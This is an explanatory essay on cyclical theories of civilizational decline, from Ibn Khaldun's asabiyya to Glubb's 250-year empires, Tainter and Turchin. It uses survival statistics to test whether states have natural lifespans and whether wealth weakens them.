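# Cyclical theories of civilizational decline and what they imply for societies made rich by AI

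## What do cyclical theories of decline claim?

Cyclical theories of decline hold that states, empires or civilizations follow a recurring course of rise, strength, weakness and end, and that much of the weakness comes from inside. The idea is ancient, and four versions get most of the attention today. The North African judge and historian Ibn Khaldun (1377) applied it to ruling dynasties in *The Muqaddimah*. Sir John Glubb (1976), a British general who had commanded Jordan's army, applied it to great powers in *The Fate of Empires and Search for Survival* and gave them about 250 years each. The American archaeologist Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, looked for a general explanation of why societies lose their institutions. Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, has built mathematical models of unrest since the early 2000s.

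Of the four theories, only Ibn Khaldun's and Glubb's describe anything like a society that grows rich, then soft, and then falls, though people often cite all four as if they did. The difference matters when using these theories to forecast what happens to a society once AI supplies most of its goods and services.

### What falls, and what counts as a fall

In 476 the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor to rule from Italy. Whether this marks a fall depends on what is supposed to have fallen. A polity is an independent political unit, such as a kingdom, a city-state or an empire, and by that measure the western Roman Empire ended. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (Middleton 2012), a review of archaeological writing on collapse, adopts a definition of civilization as the "cultural tradition in which the state is embedded". Roman civilization in this sense outlived the western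 state. New rulers took over part of it, and it went on changing in regions that now governed themselves but stayed in contact. The eastern half of the empire had an emperor in Constantinople until 1453, so a historian who treats east and west as one polity would record a large loss of territory in the fifth century rather than the end of the empire.

The end date also depends on the unit being studied. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists more than 440 states over some 5,000 years and treats Rome's change from Republic to Empire as the end of one state and the start of another. Glubb also separates the Republic from the Empire, and he ends the Empire in 180, when Marcus Aurelius died.

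Kemp calls such an event a state termination, meaning the recorded end date of a polity, whatever became of its people and culture. The term covers both the ruin of a whole society and a coup that put a new family on the Chinese throne. When the Qing replaced the Ming in 1644, a state terminated, but China still had an emperor and an examination system for choosing officials. Kemp marks the dynastic changes so that users can separate them out. His very large collection of state lifespans also leaves out about 30 cases whose statehood or dates are too uncertain, including some of the best-known collapses in the popular literature, such as those of the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization and Rapa Nui (Easter Island).

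Collapse should mean something narrower than decline. Tainter defines it as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". He uses "complexity" to mean, roughly, how many specialised roles, institutions and levels of administration a society maintains. To count as a collapse, a society must have held or been climbing towards its level of complexity for more than one or two generations, then lost it within a few decades. The fall of the western Roman Empire qualifies, but the end of the Carolingian Empire does not, and Tainter calls it merely an unsuccessful attempt at empire building.

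Not everyone uses the word his way. George Cowgill, an archaeologist whom Middleton discusses, would not call it collapse when an empire breaks up into states that each stay as complex as before, though many writers do. Tainter (2006), in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, points out that Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse* (2005) also counts a drastic fall in population as collapse. But depopulation is a poor guide to the famous cases, since the Maya and the Greeks survived the disappearance of the Classic Maya states and the palaces of Mycenaean Greece. According to *The human experience of social transformation*, archaeologists now often avoid the word or define it carefully, and some prefer "reorganization".

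Decline, a slower or milder loss, is even harder to define. Middleton warns that writers build moral and aesthetic judgements into the term, and that its supposed symptoms also appear in societies that did not later collapse. His example is the Western Zhou, a period of Chinese history that ended with a military defeat in 771 BC. The historian Li Feng blames a strategy that the last king chose and thinks the dynasty could have lasted longer without it, yet he also describes the fall as the result of a long weakening. Anyone who knows how a period ended can find decline in the years before, but Edward Shaughnessy, writing about the same centuries, concludes that 771 BC would have seemed little different from the years on either side.

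In the argument about wealth, abundance means a large supply of goods and services per person, whoever owns it, so a kingdom whose court hoards everything and a republic of comfortable farmers could be equally abundant. The argument also depends on adaptive capacity, which is the ability of a person or society to notice a new problem, respond to it and keep functioning.

A population can be well able to adapt even when its government fails. At Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico that shrank during the ninth century, residents seem to have moved to other settlements, some of them in the driest parts of the same valley. Zapotec language and customs carried on for centuries. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, suggest that people left because of growing inequality and perhaps also drought. An article from Resilience argues that the end of some states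 left most of their people more prosperous.

Older writers also disagreed about what declines. Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, wrote about constitutions: monarchy decays into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule, because heirs forget the founders' virtues, and then the cycle restarts. Sima Qian, court historian of Han China a generation or two later, wrote about ruling houses that won power by virtue and lost it through the vices of their last kings, though his scheme left room for progress. In the eighteenth century, according to Existential Crunch's *mapping out collapse research*, Edward Gibbon attributed the end of Rome to decadence and lost civic virtue. These writers were concerned with governments or states, but in the twentieth century Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee wrote about whole civilizations as cultural forms, a shift Tainter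 describes in a chapter reposted by Exploring Real History (2020). Spengler thought that every culture has a life course and that the West had already peaked. Toynbee thought civilizations grow while a creative minority finds answers to new challenges, and break down when it stops finding them. Few scholars work this way now. Existential Crunch calls the decadence view discredited because it is too simple and often ranks some cultures above others, and Kemp excludes civilizations from his data partly because nobody can agree when one begins or ends.

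### Four claims in one

Talk of "the cycle" usually runs four claims together:

1. Rise and fall recur.
2. They take a regular length of time.
3. The cause lies inside the society.
4. The internal cause is wealth.

Recurrence is the easiest claim to accept. Almost every polity of the ancient and medieval world has ended, and others took their place. That observation alone is barely a theory. In a more interesting version, the same region swings repeatedly between unity and fragmentation. Middleton notes that archaeologists have identified this pattern, which they call "pulsing", in several ancient systems. But pulsing could happen at irregular intervals, and invaders or droughts could drive it.

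The claim that decline comes at regular intervals is much bolder, and the claim that it has internal causes is a separate one. Many scholars have rejected internal causes altogether. Tainter surveys some 3,000 years of explanations for collapse, sorts them into ten categories, and finds that the most common kind attributes collapse to bad luck rather than human agency. He also observes that explanations go in and out of fashion with the issues of the day, which is a reason to be cautious about whichever one seems obvious now.

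Ibn Khaldun himself attributes a dynasty's fall to both internal weakness and attack by a rival. The weakness determines the outcome once a rival attacks, but he says a dynasty in its old age may outlast its term if no rival does.

### Where the four theories part ways

Ibn Khaldun begins with a tribe toughened by desert life. Its asabiyya, the group solidarity that lets people act and fight together, brings it to power. Luxury at first makes the new dynasty stronger, since families have more children and the rulers attract more clients, but comfort then wears the solidarity away. As a rule, he writes, a dynasty lasts no more than three generations of forty years. The culture of the cities outlasts it. The Umayyad and Abbasid caliphs took theirs from the Persians, and later dynasties took it from them.

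Glubb tells a similar story about a larger unit, the empire, by which he means any great power. An empire passes through ages of pioneers, conquest, commerce, affluence, intellect and finally decadence, over about ten generations of twenty-five years each. He has no doubt that "money is the agent which causes the decline". He sees the harm as moral, because making money, though good in itself, gradually replaces honour and service as the ambition of the ablest young people.

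Tainter's theory is only loosely cyclical, because it sets no timetable for decline. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, which take resources to maintain. Past a certain point, each addition brings a smaller benefit than the last, until collapse becomes likely. This can happen to an empire or to a chiefdom. Tainter files explanations based on decadence or lost vigour under the heading "Mystical factors".

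Turchin uses structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone first developed to explain revolutions. Hoyer, Turchin and colleagues describe three pressures that make unrest more likely when they build up together: living standards fall for most people, too many wealthy and ambitious people compete for too few elite positions, and the state runs short of money and authority. Turchin estimates that agrarian states take two to three centuries to go from stability to breakdown and back. For modern countries, he combines the relative wage (typical pay compared with output per person) with measures of elite competition and state finance in a single index of political stress.

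| Theory | Unit | Timescale | Main cause | Role of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibn Khaldun | A ruling dynasty and the group behind it | About 120 years | Loss of group solidarity | Strengthens the dynasty at first, then dissolves solidarity |
| Glubb | A great power | About 250 years | Loss of courage and sense of duty | Starts the decline |
| Tainter | Any society with an established level of complexity | No set length; the collapse itself takes a few decades | Rising cost and falling benefit of complexity | Not a cause; new resources can put collapse off |
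| Turchin | A state | Two to three centuries in agrarian states | Popular hardship, elite competition, weak state finances | Depends on who gets it |

The theories give conflicting advice in the last column. Suppose a country's output per person doubled within a generation. Ibn Khaldun and Glubb would see the new wealth itself as a danger, and would expect sharing it widely only to spread the softness. Tainter would expect a large new supply of energy or a technical advance to delay decline by supporting complexity that the society could otherwise no longer sustain. For Turchin, the effect would depend on who received the gains. If ordinary pay kept pace, pressure should fall. If the gains went to the top, the country would have resentful workers and more rich people competing for the same few offices, and it could become less stable even as average income rose.

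### What would count as evidence

The usual argument for a cycle is a list of great powers that became rich and then fell. Because the list includes only powers that declined, it cannot show how they differed from powers that did not, a flaw social scientists call selection on the outcome.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this can mislead. Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, seen that all five grew fast while their governments kept trade unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample that included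 slow growers, it accounted for 7 per cent, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly. Governments in stagnant countries had repressed labour just as often. She adds that such a simple comparison cannot prove the hypothesis false, because other factors might be hiding a real effect. It does show that the original five cases never supported the hypothesis.

In the same way, testing whether luxury leads to decline requires comparing rich polities that fell with rich ones that lasted, and with poor ones of both kinds. Because nearly every premodern polity eventually fell, the comparison has to be about how soon each one ended or how badly a given shock damaged it.

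Researchers have begun to collect broader samples. Hoyer and colleagues criticize research on past environmental crises for focusing on a few notorious collapses, and they have compiled a database of more than 150 crises, with outcomes ranging from civil war and mass death to peaceful reform. This is an improvement, but the database includes only cases that somebody judged to be crises, so it is more useful for explaining why some crises turned out worse than others than for explaining why they happened.

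Each of the four claims needs its own test. Recurrence in the stronger sense requires the same phases to follow one another in the same order more often than random ups and downs would produce. Long plateaus would count against it.

An average lifespan doesn't show that states end on a regular schedule, since any set of things that end has an average lifespan. If every state had a 1-in-200 chance of ending each year, whatever its age, the average lifespan would be 200 years, but about four in ten states would end within their first century and more than a third would last longer than the average. If states had a natural lifespan, their actual lifespans would cluster around some value, or their risk of ending would rise as they approached it.

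Internal causes are more credible when societies fare differently after the same shock, and when someone can measure the weakness beforehand. Without that measurement the argument is circular, because a dynasty's fall is blamed on lost solidarity and is also the only proof that solidarity was lost. Hoyer and colleagues offer some evidence for internal causes. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires survived decades of famine and plague, whereas China's Tang dynasty and Russia's Romanovs fell without any major environmental stress. This is evidence against climate as a sufficient explanation, but it doesn't rule out other outside causes, since the Romanovs lost their throne during a world war.

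The claim about wealth is the hardest to test, because wealth and power arrive together. Ibn Khaldun himself says that prosperity follows from royal authority and grows with the territory a dynasty holds. Any empire large enough for its fall to be famous will have been rich beforehand, even if riches did no harm. Evidence would support the claim if, among polities of similar size and age, the richer ones ended sooner or handled comparable shocks worse, and if solidarity dropped only after the wealth came. If rich polities lasted as long as poor ones, or if trouble typically began when revenue and wages were falling, the evidence would favour Tainter or Turchin over Ibn Khaldun and Glubb.

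## Do empires have a natural lifespan?

The claim that great powers last about 250 years rests on a table of eleven cases in Glubb's essay. In larger collections of empires and states, durations vary enormously and don't cluster around 250 years, so the table is weaker evidence than its nearly uniform durations suggest. Researchers still disagree about the separate question of whether states grow more fragile with age.

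| Great power | Years | Glubb's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria | 247 | 859–612 BC |
| Persia (from Cyrus onwards) | 208 | 538–330 BC |
| Greece (from Alexander onwards) | 231 | 331–100 BC |
| Roman Republic | 233 | 260–27 BC |
| Roman Empire | 207 | 27 BC–AD 180 |
| Arab Empire | 246 | 634–880 |
| Mameluke Empire (Egypt and Syria) | 267 | 1250–1517 |
| Ottoman Empire | 250 | 1320–1570 |
| Spain | 250 | 1500–1750 |
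| Romanov Russia | 234 | 1682–1916 |
| Britain | 250 | 1700–1950 |

The empires lasted 238 years on average, with a standard deviation of only 18 years. Glubb concludes that technology makes no difference to how long an empire lasts. The Assyrians marched on foot and fought with spears, while the British had railways and artillery, yet both empires lasted about 250 years. Glubb counts in generations because, he says, the human generation is one of the few measures that has stayed the same since the Assyrians.

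### From pioneers to decadence

Glubb's first age begins when a poor and obscure people suddenly expands beyond its homeland. The Arabs, for example, attacked the Roman and Persian empires in 633 and destroyed the Persian one within twenty years. In the age of conquests, the newcomers adopt the weapons and discipline of the empires they attack. Conquest puts a large territory under one government, which makes trade easier. In the age of commerce, merchants grow rich while schools still raise boys to be tough and dutiful.

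In Glubb's age of affluence, students want qualifications that lead to high salaries, and the state builds walls and pays off its enemies instead of fighting them. Rich patrons establish universities, and in the age of intellect people argue endlessly and do little. Decadence comes last, and Glubb lists seven signs of it: defensiveness, pessimism, materialism, frivolity, an influx of foreigners, the welfare state and a weakening of religion.

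Glubb's fullest example is Baghdad. Historians there in the early tenth century complained about corrupt officials, loose sexual morals and the influence of popular singers. Women were entering the law and other professions, and the city adopted a five-day week. Glubb could hardly believe how much this resembled the Britain of his own day. But his table ends the Arab Empire in 880, before any of this happened, and he says the five-day week arrived when trade was already declining. The burst of university building he offers as typical of the age of intellect took place in the eleventh century, under the sultan Malik Shah. Many of the signs of decadence therefore appeared after the fall they are supposed to explain, and some appeared in a society that was getting poorer.

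The Mamelukes are also an awkward case for Glubb. They were slave soldiers from the steppes who seized Egypt in 1250 and kept recruiting their ruling class from boys born in what is now southern Russia. Even the sultans had started as private soldiers. No line of families was growing softer over ten generations, yet Glubb treats the Mamelukes' 267 years as a sign of how universal the pattern is. He thinks decadence comes from a person's surroundings and wears off when people emigrate, which could explain how newcomers became decadent but leaves little reason to measure the process in generations.

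### How the dates produce the pattern

Glubb admits that his dates are "largely arbitrary", because empires seldom begin or end on a particular day. He means this as a minor caveat, but the freedom to choose dates is enough to produce the regular lifespans he finds.

Glubb dates the end of the Ottoman Empire to 1570, although its armies besieged Vienna in 1683 and its last sultan lost his throne in 1922. The date doesn't fit his own stages either. He places the empire's "High Noon", the passage from conquest to affluence, in the reign of Suleiman the Magnificent, who died in 1566, which leaves four years for most of the age of affluence and all of the ages of intellect and decadence. He says Spain's empire ended with the loss of its colonies, but he dates the end to 1750, decades before the mainland American colonies broke away in the early nineteenth century. He starts counting the Romanov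 empire in 1682, although the Romanovs took the Russian throne in 1613.

Glubb splits Rome into the Republic and the Empire, which turns one long case into two of about the expected length. He ends the Empire in 180 because, he argues, it survived after that only in name, amid civil wars and invasions. The split still conflicts with his sequence of stages, because he ends the Republic and begins the Empire under Augustus, whose age he calls Rome's high noon. That leaves the Republic without a period of decay and the Empire without pioneers.

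Changing these two cases alone removes the pattern. If Rome is counted as a single power from 260 BC to AD 476 and the Ottoman Empire's end is dated to 1922, the mean lifespan rises to 327 years and the standard deviation rises from 18 to 183 years.

The choice of cases matters too. Glubb leaves Nebuchadnezzar's Babylonian empire, which fell after some 74 years, out of his table, explaining that not every empire lives out its full span. Adding it to his original eleven nearly triples the standard deviation of the lifespans, to 51 years. The table also omits the Mongols, one of his examples of a sudden outburst, as well as India, China and South America, which he says he left out because he knows nothing about them. He compares empires that fall early to people who die in infancy or in accidents. But we know about the human lifespan from everyone's deaths, including those of the young, and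 a table that leaves out empires that fell early can't establish a lifespan for empires.

### Risk at each age

The hazard rate helps show whether empires have a natural lifespan. It is the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the next interval of time. In humans, the risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years of age, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If empires' lifespans followed a bell curve with Glubb's mean and spread, about 2 per cent of empires would have ended by the age of 200, and only about 2 per cent would still exist at 275. The hazard would be very low for two centuries and then rise sharply.

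The simplest alternative is a hazard that never changes. Lifespans then follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of lasting at least *t* years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the mean lifespan. Statisticians call this distribution memoryless. Take an empire that has already lasted *t* years. Its chance of lasting another *s* years is e^(−(t+s)/τ) divided by e^(−t/τ), which comes to e^(−s/τ). The empire's age has cancelled out.

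In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. An emperor who had ruled for two decades had the same even chance of ruling for another ten years as one who had just taken the throne.

An empire's risk of collapse could also fall with age. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting the collapse of societies, describes an idea that the writer Nassim Taleb extended to human projects, including civilizations. On this view, the longer a civilization has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue, so the oldest empires would be the safest.

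### Do old states fall more often?

Samuel Arbesman (2011) concluded in *The Life-Spans of Empires* that an empire's age does not affect its risk of ending. He used 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600, whose dates Rein Taagepera had compiled in the 1970s, and found that an exponential curve with a mean of about 220 years described their lifespans well. In his data, which Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints, 18 of the 41 empires (44 per cent) ended within their first century. Another 8 of the remaining 23 (35 per cent) ended in their second century, and 6 of the 15 still left (40 per cent) ended in their third. These numbers are small, but they show no steady rise in risk. Only three of the 41 empires lasted between 207 and 267 years, the range that contains every case in Glubb's table.

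*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years, using a database that economists had built to study trade. The empires' lifespans again followed an exponential distribution, with a mean of 298 years.

| | Cases | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glubb | 11 | 238 | 246 | 18 |
| Arbesman | 41 | about 220 | 130 | about 200 |
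| Ciliberti | 168 | 298 | 210 | 310 |

In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean and the median is about 69 per cent of the mean. Ciliberti's figures closely fit this pattern. If lifespans are distributed this way with a mean of 298 years, about 43 per cent of empires would reach 250, and only about one in eleven would last between 207 and 267 years. Any empire, whether new or four centuries old, would have about a 15 per cent chance of ending in the next 50 years. Ciliberti suggests that an old empire's experience doesn't make it safer, because its rivals keep adapting too. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect.

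*Contact Inequality* (2020), an astronomy paper that roughly models how long technological civilizations survive, reports that the lifetimes of past human civilizations fit an exponential distribution with a mean of 336 years. However, it describes the sample as unrepresentative and biased.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues, reached a different answer. In two samples of premodern states, it found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. The paper used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study deaths in a group of patients. One sample had 324 states from MOROS, Kemp's dataset of state lifespans. The other had 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of coded information on past societies, though some historians dispute its coding.

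According to BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), an article by some of the researchers, the team tested both the earliest and the latest credible dates for each state, and the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived and often end in succession quarrels. The paper's summary, quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), makes only the modest claim that new states seem to have "some benefit of youth", which fades over about 200 years.

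### Why the studies disagree

One possible reason is that the studies count different things. In Ciliberti's database, the Roman and Byzantine empires are a single entity that lasted over a thousand years, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate entry. If the Chinese dynasties were combined in the same way, a few very long lifespans would replace many ordinary ones. He argues that this would not change his results much.

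Two long-lived cases affect Ciliberti's figures, however. Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India each lasted around 2,000 years in his data, and without them the mean falls to 277 years and the standard deviation to about 250. A hazard that rises mildly with age would produce a spread somewhat smaller than the mean, but in a sample of this size the difference could easily be chance. Kemp left Elam out of MOROS, along with Venice, another of Ciliberti's five longest cases.

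A second possibility is that short-lived states are missing from the records. A kingdom that lasted fifteen years is less likely to get an encyclopedia entry than one that lasted three hundred. If enough of them are missing, young states will look safer than they were, and the hazard will seem to rise with age even if it was constant. Kemp's rules could add to this effect, because MOROS counts a polity as a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. That would rule out many conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died. Ciliberti's list, by contrast, includes Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom and the Third Reich, both short-lived.

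Even Arbesman's data contain fewer short-lived empires than a constant risk of collapse would predict. If that risk were constant and empires lasted 220 years on average, about eight of his 41 should have ended within fifty years, but only two did. Either very young empires were safer, or the list omits some short-lived ones. About ten missing empires would explain the shortfall.

Missing states can't easily explain all of Scheffer's result, though. They should affect the first few decades most, but he finds the risk still rising in the second century. Missing records could explain that only if states that lasted a hundred years were also much harder to find than states that lasted two hundred. This may be true of kingdoms in poorly documented regions, but it is less plausible in general.

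The agreement between Kemp's two samples is also weaker evidence than it seems. The samples overlap, because he built MOROS partly from Seshat, and both rely on the dates that experts conventionally give for the start and end of a state.

A third explanation is weak tests, which make the findings of no ageing less convincing. Ciliberti compares his data with the exponential curve using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed shares of survivors at any age. He gets a p-value of 0.71, meaning that a gap at least this large would be common if the curve were correct. He calls this strong evidence for the exponential model, although he adds in a footnote that a high p-value doesn't prove it.

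The footnote is closer to the truth. With 168 cases, the standard version of this test rejects a curve only if the gap between the curve and the data exceeds about ten percentage points. The exponential curve predicts that 15 per cent of empires end within their first fifty years. If the true figure were 7 per cent, young empires would be much less likely to end than the curve predicts, but the test could fail to detect the difference.

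Ciliberti also sets τ equal to the mean of the same 168 lifespans he uses to test the curve. The standard test is valid only for a curve chosen in advance, and fitting the curve to the data first makes the match look better than it is. Correcting for this would lower the p-value, though probably not to the usual cut-off of 0.05.

*A survey of tests for exponentiality with application to historic data* (2018) describes better tests that check the memoryless property directly, by comparing the share of cases surviving *x* + *y* years with the share surviving *x* years multiplied by the share surviving *y*. Another approach is to fit a Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter, *k*, to the exponential. The hazard rises with age if *k* is above 1, stays constant if *k* equals 1, and falls if *k* is below 1 (*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, 2021). But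 a Weibull curve can't describe a risk that rises for two centuries and then levels off, so it too might blur the pattern that Scheffer reports.

Conclusions can depend more on method than on data. Tony Harper analysed lifespans that Kemp had published in 2019 and came to opposite conclusions in two papers. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* finds that a civilization's risk of ending rises sharply in old age, while *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds that the risk is constant. The first paper adds little to the case for ageing because its results are inconsistent. It says that half of its 87 civilizations survived for about 840 years, but a curve that it fits to the same lifespans, ranked from longest to shortest, puts the middle lifespan at only about 240 years.

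On balance, Scheffer's finding that states age is better supported, because his samples are larger and the studies that found no ageing used methods that could have missed it. The size of the effect is much less certain, since short-lived states missing from the data could account for part of it.

The levelling off after 200 years could occur even if individual states went on ageing, because fragile states tend to end sooner, which lowers the average risk among the survivors. Suppose that half of all states face a 1 per cent risk of ending each year, the other half face a 0.25 per cent risk, and neither risk ever changes. After two centuries most of the fragile states have gone, and the average risk among the survivors has fallen from about 0.6 to 0.4 per cent, although no state has become any safer.

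### What ageing would say about wealth

Scheffer's result doesn't support a 250-year lifespan. The risk stops rising at about 200 years, when it would have to rise sharply to fit Glubb's pattern, and some states last for millennia. The closest thing to a fixed limit comes from China, where dynasties over the past two thousand years rarely lasted more than about 300 years, according to Washington State University. Even a limit like that wouldn't explain why the dynasties ended.

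Droughts and earthquakes are no more likely to strike older states, so if a state's risk of ending does rise with age, that suggests older states cope with such shocks less well. This would support the general idea of internal decline, which all four theorists share, but not Glubb's version in particular. Scheffer and colleagues propose environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible mechanisms, but not luxury. Growing complexity is close to Tainter's theory, and inequality to Turchin's.

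A simulation can also produce lifespans of about the right length without any moral decline. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states in which the population grows until there are no elite positions left to fill, and the state then breaks down. The first states in the model last around 500 years. Their successors start with larger populations, so they reach the limit sooner and last only about 200. Roughly 30 per cent of the simulated states break down this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The model shows that a lifespan of two centuries is not by itself evidence of moral decline, though it can't show that real states worked like this.

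Some of the evidence for ageing comes from societies that few people would call affluent. The BBC article describes studies of the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the maize-growing Pueblo societies of the American south-west. Both went through repeated crises, and their populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before a collapse. The Pueblo cycles of growth and contraction averaged about two centuries. If maize farmers lost resilience on the same timescale as empires, luxury can't be the only cause of ageing.

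Ciliberti's data on territory pose another problem for any account of long decay. He estimates an empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their maximum size and typically stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably before they ended, over about the last fifth of their existence. But an empire can weaken inside unchanged borders, and these data wouldn't show it.

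These findings don't show that wealth is harmless, and neither would a risk of collapse that stayed constant with age. Spain went from conquering Granada to conquering Mexico within fifty years, while other empires took much longer to grow rich. If luxury starts to harm an empire as soon as it arrives, and it arrives at a different age in each empire, the average risk across all of them could stay flat even though wealth was harmful. None of these studies compares richer and poorer states of the same age, so none can separate the effects of wealth from those of age.

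## Does comfort destroy the solidarity that builds states?

The ages at which states end can't show whether wealth weakened them, so the case against luxury depends on explaining how it would do so. Ibn Khaldun gave the most detailed explanation, but he thought comfort was only one of the causes that destroyed a conquering group's solidarity, and the historical evidence supports the others better. Shared danger seems to hold people together more than poverty does.

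### How a tribe wins a throne

Ibn Khaldun writes that walls and the government protect townspeople from attack. Desert nomads have neither, so the young men of the tribe must defend its camps, and they fight well only if they care about one another. A man with no relatives beside him slips away on the day of battle because he expects nobody to help him. Groups without strong mutual loyalty therefore can't survive in the desert.

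This loyalty, asabiyya, usually begins with kinship, but Ibn Khaldun thinks people develop it by growing up together and helping each other in danger, not through blood itself. He calls a pedigree "something imaginary", useful only for the close contact it brings. Clients and allies who live with a tribe can come to share its solidarity, while distant cousins who know of their relationship only from genealogies feel very little.

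Solidarity leads to power because groups compete. Within a tribe, one family gathers a following strong enough to lead the rest, and the united tribe then attacks its neighbours. Each group it defeats adds to its strength, so it picks larger targets until it can match the ruling dynasty. The tribe replaces the dynasty if it is old and weak, but a dynasty that is still strong may take the tribe into its service, as the Abbasid caliphs did with the Turks. If the tribe settles for a comfortable share of the dynasty's revenue, it loses its chance to rule.

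Religion can make a united group much stronger. Ibn Khaldun credits Islam with ending the jealousies between Arab tribes, and he reports that about 30,000 Muslims defeated 120,000 Persians at al-Qadisiyya in the 630s. But he thinks a preacher without a tribe's support will fail. He writes with some contempt about al-Abbas, who led a rising in northern Morocco in the early fourteenth century, captured a town, and died forty days after the rising began.

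### Why the winners weaken

Solidarity first breaks down between the ruler and his relatives. During the conquest he shares the revenue and glory with them because he can't win without them. Once he is secure, they become his most dangerous rivals, since they have as good a claim to the throne as he does. He pushes them out of office and appoints outsiders who owe him everything. The Abbasids, for instance, gave the post of chief minister to the Barmecides, a Persian family. The excluded relatives come to hate the ruler and wait for his luck to turn. Their sons grow up thinking of army pay as a wage, which few people are willing to die for.

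The treasury also runs short. Courtiers and soldiers get used to expensive living and need larger allowances, but tax revenue doesn't grow to match. A treasury that pays 30,000 soldiers can pay only 20,000 once their allowances have risen by half. Ibn Khaldun describes allowances rising and the army shrinking several times, until it is too small to defend the country. Raising taxes makes the shortage worse. He observes that young dynasties collect more revenue from low taxes than old ones do from high taxes, because farmers and merchants stop investing when they can't expect a profit. Economists now call this relationship the Laffer curve. Some rulers go into trade to raise money, but nobody dares to bid against them, so they ruin the merchants who pay most of the taxes.

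Comfort does its damage by changing people's character. The founders' grandchildren have never had to find their way across a desert or defend a camp. They still ride well and wear the right uniforms, but they rely on others to protect them. Ibn Khaldun compares them to gazelles and wild donkeys, which lose their vigour when tamed.

People usually mean only this last process when they say that wealth makes a society soft. The others could happen without it. A ruler could purge his cousins in a poor kingdom, and a state could run out of money while its soldiers were as brave as ever. In Ibn Khaldun's cases, these processes tend to happen together over the same few generations, so we can't tell from a dynasty's fall which one caused it.

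Ibn Khaldun doesn't believe that hardship is enough to make people strong. His main example of a people without solidarity is the Israelites whom Moses led out of Egypt. Generations of oppression had left them too meek to fight for the land Moses promised them. In his reading, God kept them in the desert for forty years so that a new generation could grow up without the memory of servitude. He sees much the same meekness in tribes that pay taxes to someone else. The nomads he admires are poor, but they are also armed and nobody rules them, and he credits their independence at least as much as their poverty.

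A dynasty can also put off its decline by recruiting soldiers from outside. The Almohads, a Berber dynasty, recruited from tougher tribes when their own people had grown used to luxury, and Ibn Khaldun says this gave the dynasty new life. In Egypt, the Mamelukes did the same with slave recruits. Ibn Khaldun thinks this only delays the end, but it doesn't require the court to give up its wealth.

### Where he thought the cycle applied

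Ibn Khaldun took most of his cases from Islamic history: the Umayyad and Abbasid caliphates, the small kingdoms of Muslim Spain, and the Berber dynasties that ruled Morocco and its neighbours. He also used Persian, Byzantine and Israelite examples. At first he planned to write only about the Maghrib, or north-west Africa, because he didn't know enough about the East, but he added eastern history later. In his own region, Arab tribes had taken over much of the Berbers' land, and plague had emptied many towns in the mid-fourteenth century.

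Ibn Khaldun also held that government is easy and needs little solidarity where there are no armed tribes, a condition that popular versions of his theory leave out. In a country full of them, he says, a dynasty has constant trouble because each tribe thinks itself strong enough to rebel. His example of easy government is Egypt, a rich country whose rulers he describes as peaceful and firmly established. By his account, then, a wealthy state can be stable if no cohesive rival is near enough to threaten it.

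In *Muslim Society* (1981), the anthropologist Ernest Gellner built his own theory of Muslim societies on Ibn Khaldun's. He thought the cycle described dry regions where governments couldn't control the tribes beyond the towns, and he treated the Ottoman Empire, which lasted six centuries, as the great exception.

The Abbasids show how hard it is to test Ibn Khaldun's theory, even on a dynasty he wrote about. He says that their Arab solidarity had gone by the reigns of al-Mutasim and his son, which ended in 847, but the Mongols didn't kill the last caliph of Baghdad until 1258. He explains the four-century gap by saying that subjects obey an old dynasty from habit, almost as an article of faith, and that foreign soldiers held most of the real power. Both points are reasonable. But if a dynasty can survive for four centuries after losing its solidarity, we can learn very little from its dates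 about whether solidarity kept it going.

### Turchin's frontier model

Scheidel (2026) points out in *Toward a new universal history* that Ibn Khaldun has been prominent in Peter Turchin's thinking. Turchin kept the idea that states rise and fall with their asabiyya, or group solidarity, but changed the explanation of what strengthens and weakens it. In his theory, solidarity grows on metaethnic frontiers, where peoples with very different religions, languages or ways of life meet and fight. The members of each group there must cooperate or their neighbours will destroy them. Far from the frontier, nobody faces that threat, so people can get away with letting others fight and pay, and cooperation decays.

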